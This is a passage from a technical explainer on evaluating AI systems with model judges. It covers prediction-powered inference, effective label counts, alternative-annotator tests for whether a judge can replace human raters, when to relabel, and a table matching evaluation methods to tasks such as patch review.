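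A judge that agrees closely with people can still be unreliable for comparing systems. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce a statistically significant difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The simulated judges had systematic biases, so 37% isn't a typical rate.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, people label a random sample of the outputs and the judge grades all of them. The estimated pass rate is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs plus the average difference between the human and judge grades (human minus judge) on the labelled ones. This method doesn't need separate estimates of r and s.

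Suppose the judge passes 80% of 900 unlabelled patches. On 100 labelled patches, people pass 73 and the judge passes 81. The estimate is 80 + (73 − 81), or 72%. In general,

estimate = human average + λ·(judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items)

with λ = 1 in the basic version. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. As a judge gets worse, the best λ approaches 0 and the estimate falls back on the human labels, whereas the pass-rate correction becomes unstable.

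Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the basic version has a lower variance than the pass-rate correction in large samples. Their formulas give these results for the judge with r = 0.95 and s = 0.60, with 73% of patches acceptable, 100 random labels and a very large number of judge verdicts:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
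| Human labels alone | 4.5 points |
| Pass-rate correction | 5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 3.5 points |

Arawjo expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels,

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²·(1 − N_lab/N))

where N_lab is the number of labelled items, N is the total and ρ is the correlation between the judge and people. For this judge ρ² is about 0.37, so 100 labels among 1,000 patches are worth about 151. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below about 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Thirty labels may be enough to correct an average, but if 15% of patches are bad, they will include only four or five bad ones, which is far too few to measure the catch rate.

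Instead of assuming constant error rates, these methods assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the set the team wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if good items are more common in the labelled set than in the rest. Choosing items to label because earlier results looked interesting also breaks the assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers, though newer versions of the methods allow teams to choose items based on earlier results.

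A team comparing two agents therefore needs a random labelled sample from each. In Fiedler's biology comparison, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. The overestimate was nearly the same with either judge. With judges this weak, the method relies mostly on the human labels, so the particular questions in the labelled set may explain much of the error.

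### Whether a judge can replace a rater

A judge that is accurate on average may still be unable to replace a human rater on individual items. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether it can, which requires at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one rater at a time and compares how well the judge and that rater agree with the remaining raters on each item. A tie counts as a win for both. Suppose three maintainers label 100 patches. With the first maintainer set aside, the judge and that maintainer agree equally well with the other two on 80 patches, the judge agrees better on 8, and the maintainer agrees better on 12. The judge therefore does at least as well as the maintainer on 88% of patches, and the maintainer does at least as well as the judge on 92%.

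Because people cost more than the judge, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the human figure, so the judge can beat a person even if its own figure is slightly lower. Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A t-test then checks whether the judge's figure is significantly above the reduced human figure. In this example, the judge beats the maintainer with ε = 0.2 but not with ε = 0.1. After an adjustment for testing several raters, the judge passes overall if it beats at least half of them.

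Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some type of prompt. Results varied by the property being rated. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a single overall result for lesion rating would hide that difference.

When bad items are rare, the allowance can let a judge pass the standard test without catching any of them. Suppose 15% of 300 patches are bad and three maintainers label every patch correctly. A judge that approves every patch does worse than each maintainer on 15% of them, which is within the 20-point allowance for experts. A sample of 300 is large enough for statistical significance, so the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for unbalanced labels, and a team that wants to block rare failures should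 use it or also report the share of bad items the judge catches.

Calderon and colleagues warn that weak raters can also make a judge look good, so they ask researchers to report how well the raters agree. The test also needs many labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, and the share of raters the judge beat was uninformative.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, whose authors include all three creators of the original test, point out that 11 of their 20 datasets don't meet the requirements of the existing tests, which need the same raters for every item. Their version takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of them,

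α with judge − α of people + 0.1·(1 − α of people) > 0

The judge may increase disagreement by up to 10%. This version would reject the judge that passes everything, because the allowance is zero when people agree perfectly.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, in 201 pairings of a judge and a dataset. Judges prompted to reason step by step passed in 71 pairings (35%). With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 95 (47%), but choosing the best of several attempts makes lucky passes more likely. On one image dataset with known answers, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

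In simulations, a judge giving random answers could pass the new test when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that no test based on human labels can reliably detect an error that the judge shares with the human labelers, such as not knowing Django's `assertIs` rule.

### When to check again

The type of change determines which labels a team can keep. If only the judge changes, the old labels are still valid, so the team can run the new judge on the same items without more human labeling. The new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results after such a change, so a fixed pass mark needs particular care.

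If the agent changes, the team needs labels for the agent's new outputs, which may contain different mistakes. Meta's recalibrated judge, for example, improved on current patches and got worse on older ones. If the rules change, as Flask's did for issue numbers, some old labels become wrong, and the team has to relabel the affected items before testing any judge on them.

### Matching the method to the task

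*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that model judges may replace people where the property being judged is well defined and errors do little harm, while experts remain the standard for matters such as safety and mental health. The table applies the same reasoning to the tasks in the earlier studies. The third column lists the measured results, and the last column lists what a team would have to infer from them.

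| Task | Suggested method | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between chat answers that differ clearly in quality | Judge alone | Nearly 100% agreement with people when one chatbot was much better | The team's own users have similar preferences |
| Marking answers when a correct one exists | Judge with the reference answer | 36 of 54 judges correlated with people at 0.80 or more | The reference covers every valid answer |
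| Checking clear criteria in a long record | Judge with the full record, one criterion at a time | Best balanced accuracy of 89.4 on coding records | The criteria cover everything that matters |
| Deciding whether a patch fixes a known bug | Judge with a revised rubric, then human review of the patches it passes | 49 of 71 bad patches caught and 41 of 44 good ones passed | The results hold outside Google |
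| Enforcing an exact rule, such as a length limit | Coded check | Engineers accepted 87% of the sampled SWE-CC checkers | Code makes fewer errors than a judge on the same rule |
| Applying a written convention that needs interpretation | Judge with the rule and nearby code, with human review before blocking | Developers' assessments matched a judge's verdicts on design constraints 81% of the time | Other conventions are about as hard to judge |
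| Enforcing a policy that differs from usual standards | Human review, unless the judge's verdicts change correctly with the policy | Judges changed about 5% of verdicts when more than 15% should have changed | Judges resist unusual coding rules in the same way |
| Deciding whether a project wants a change | Human review by maintainers | Meta's recalibrated judge failed only 12 of 23 abandoned patches | Maintainers know the missing reasons, although they too can be inconsistent |
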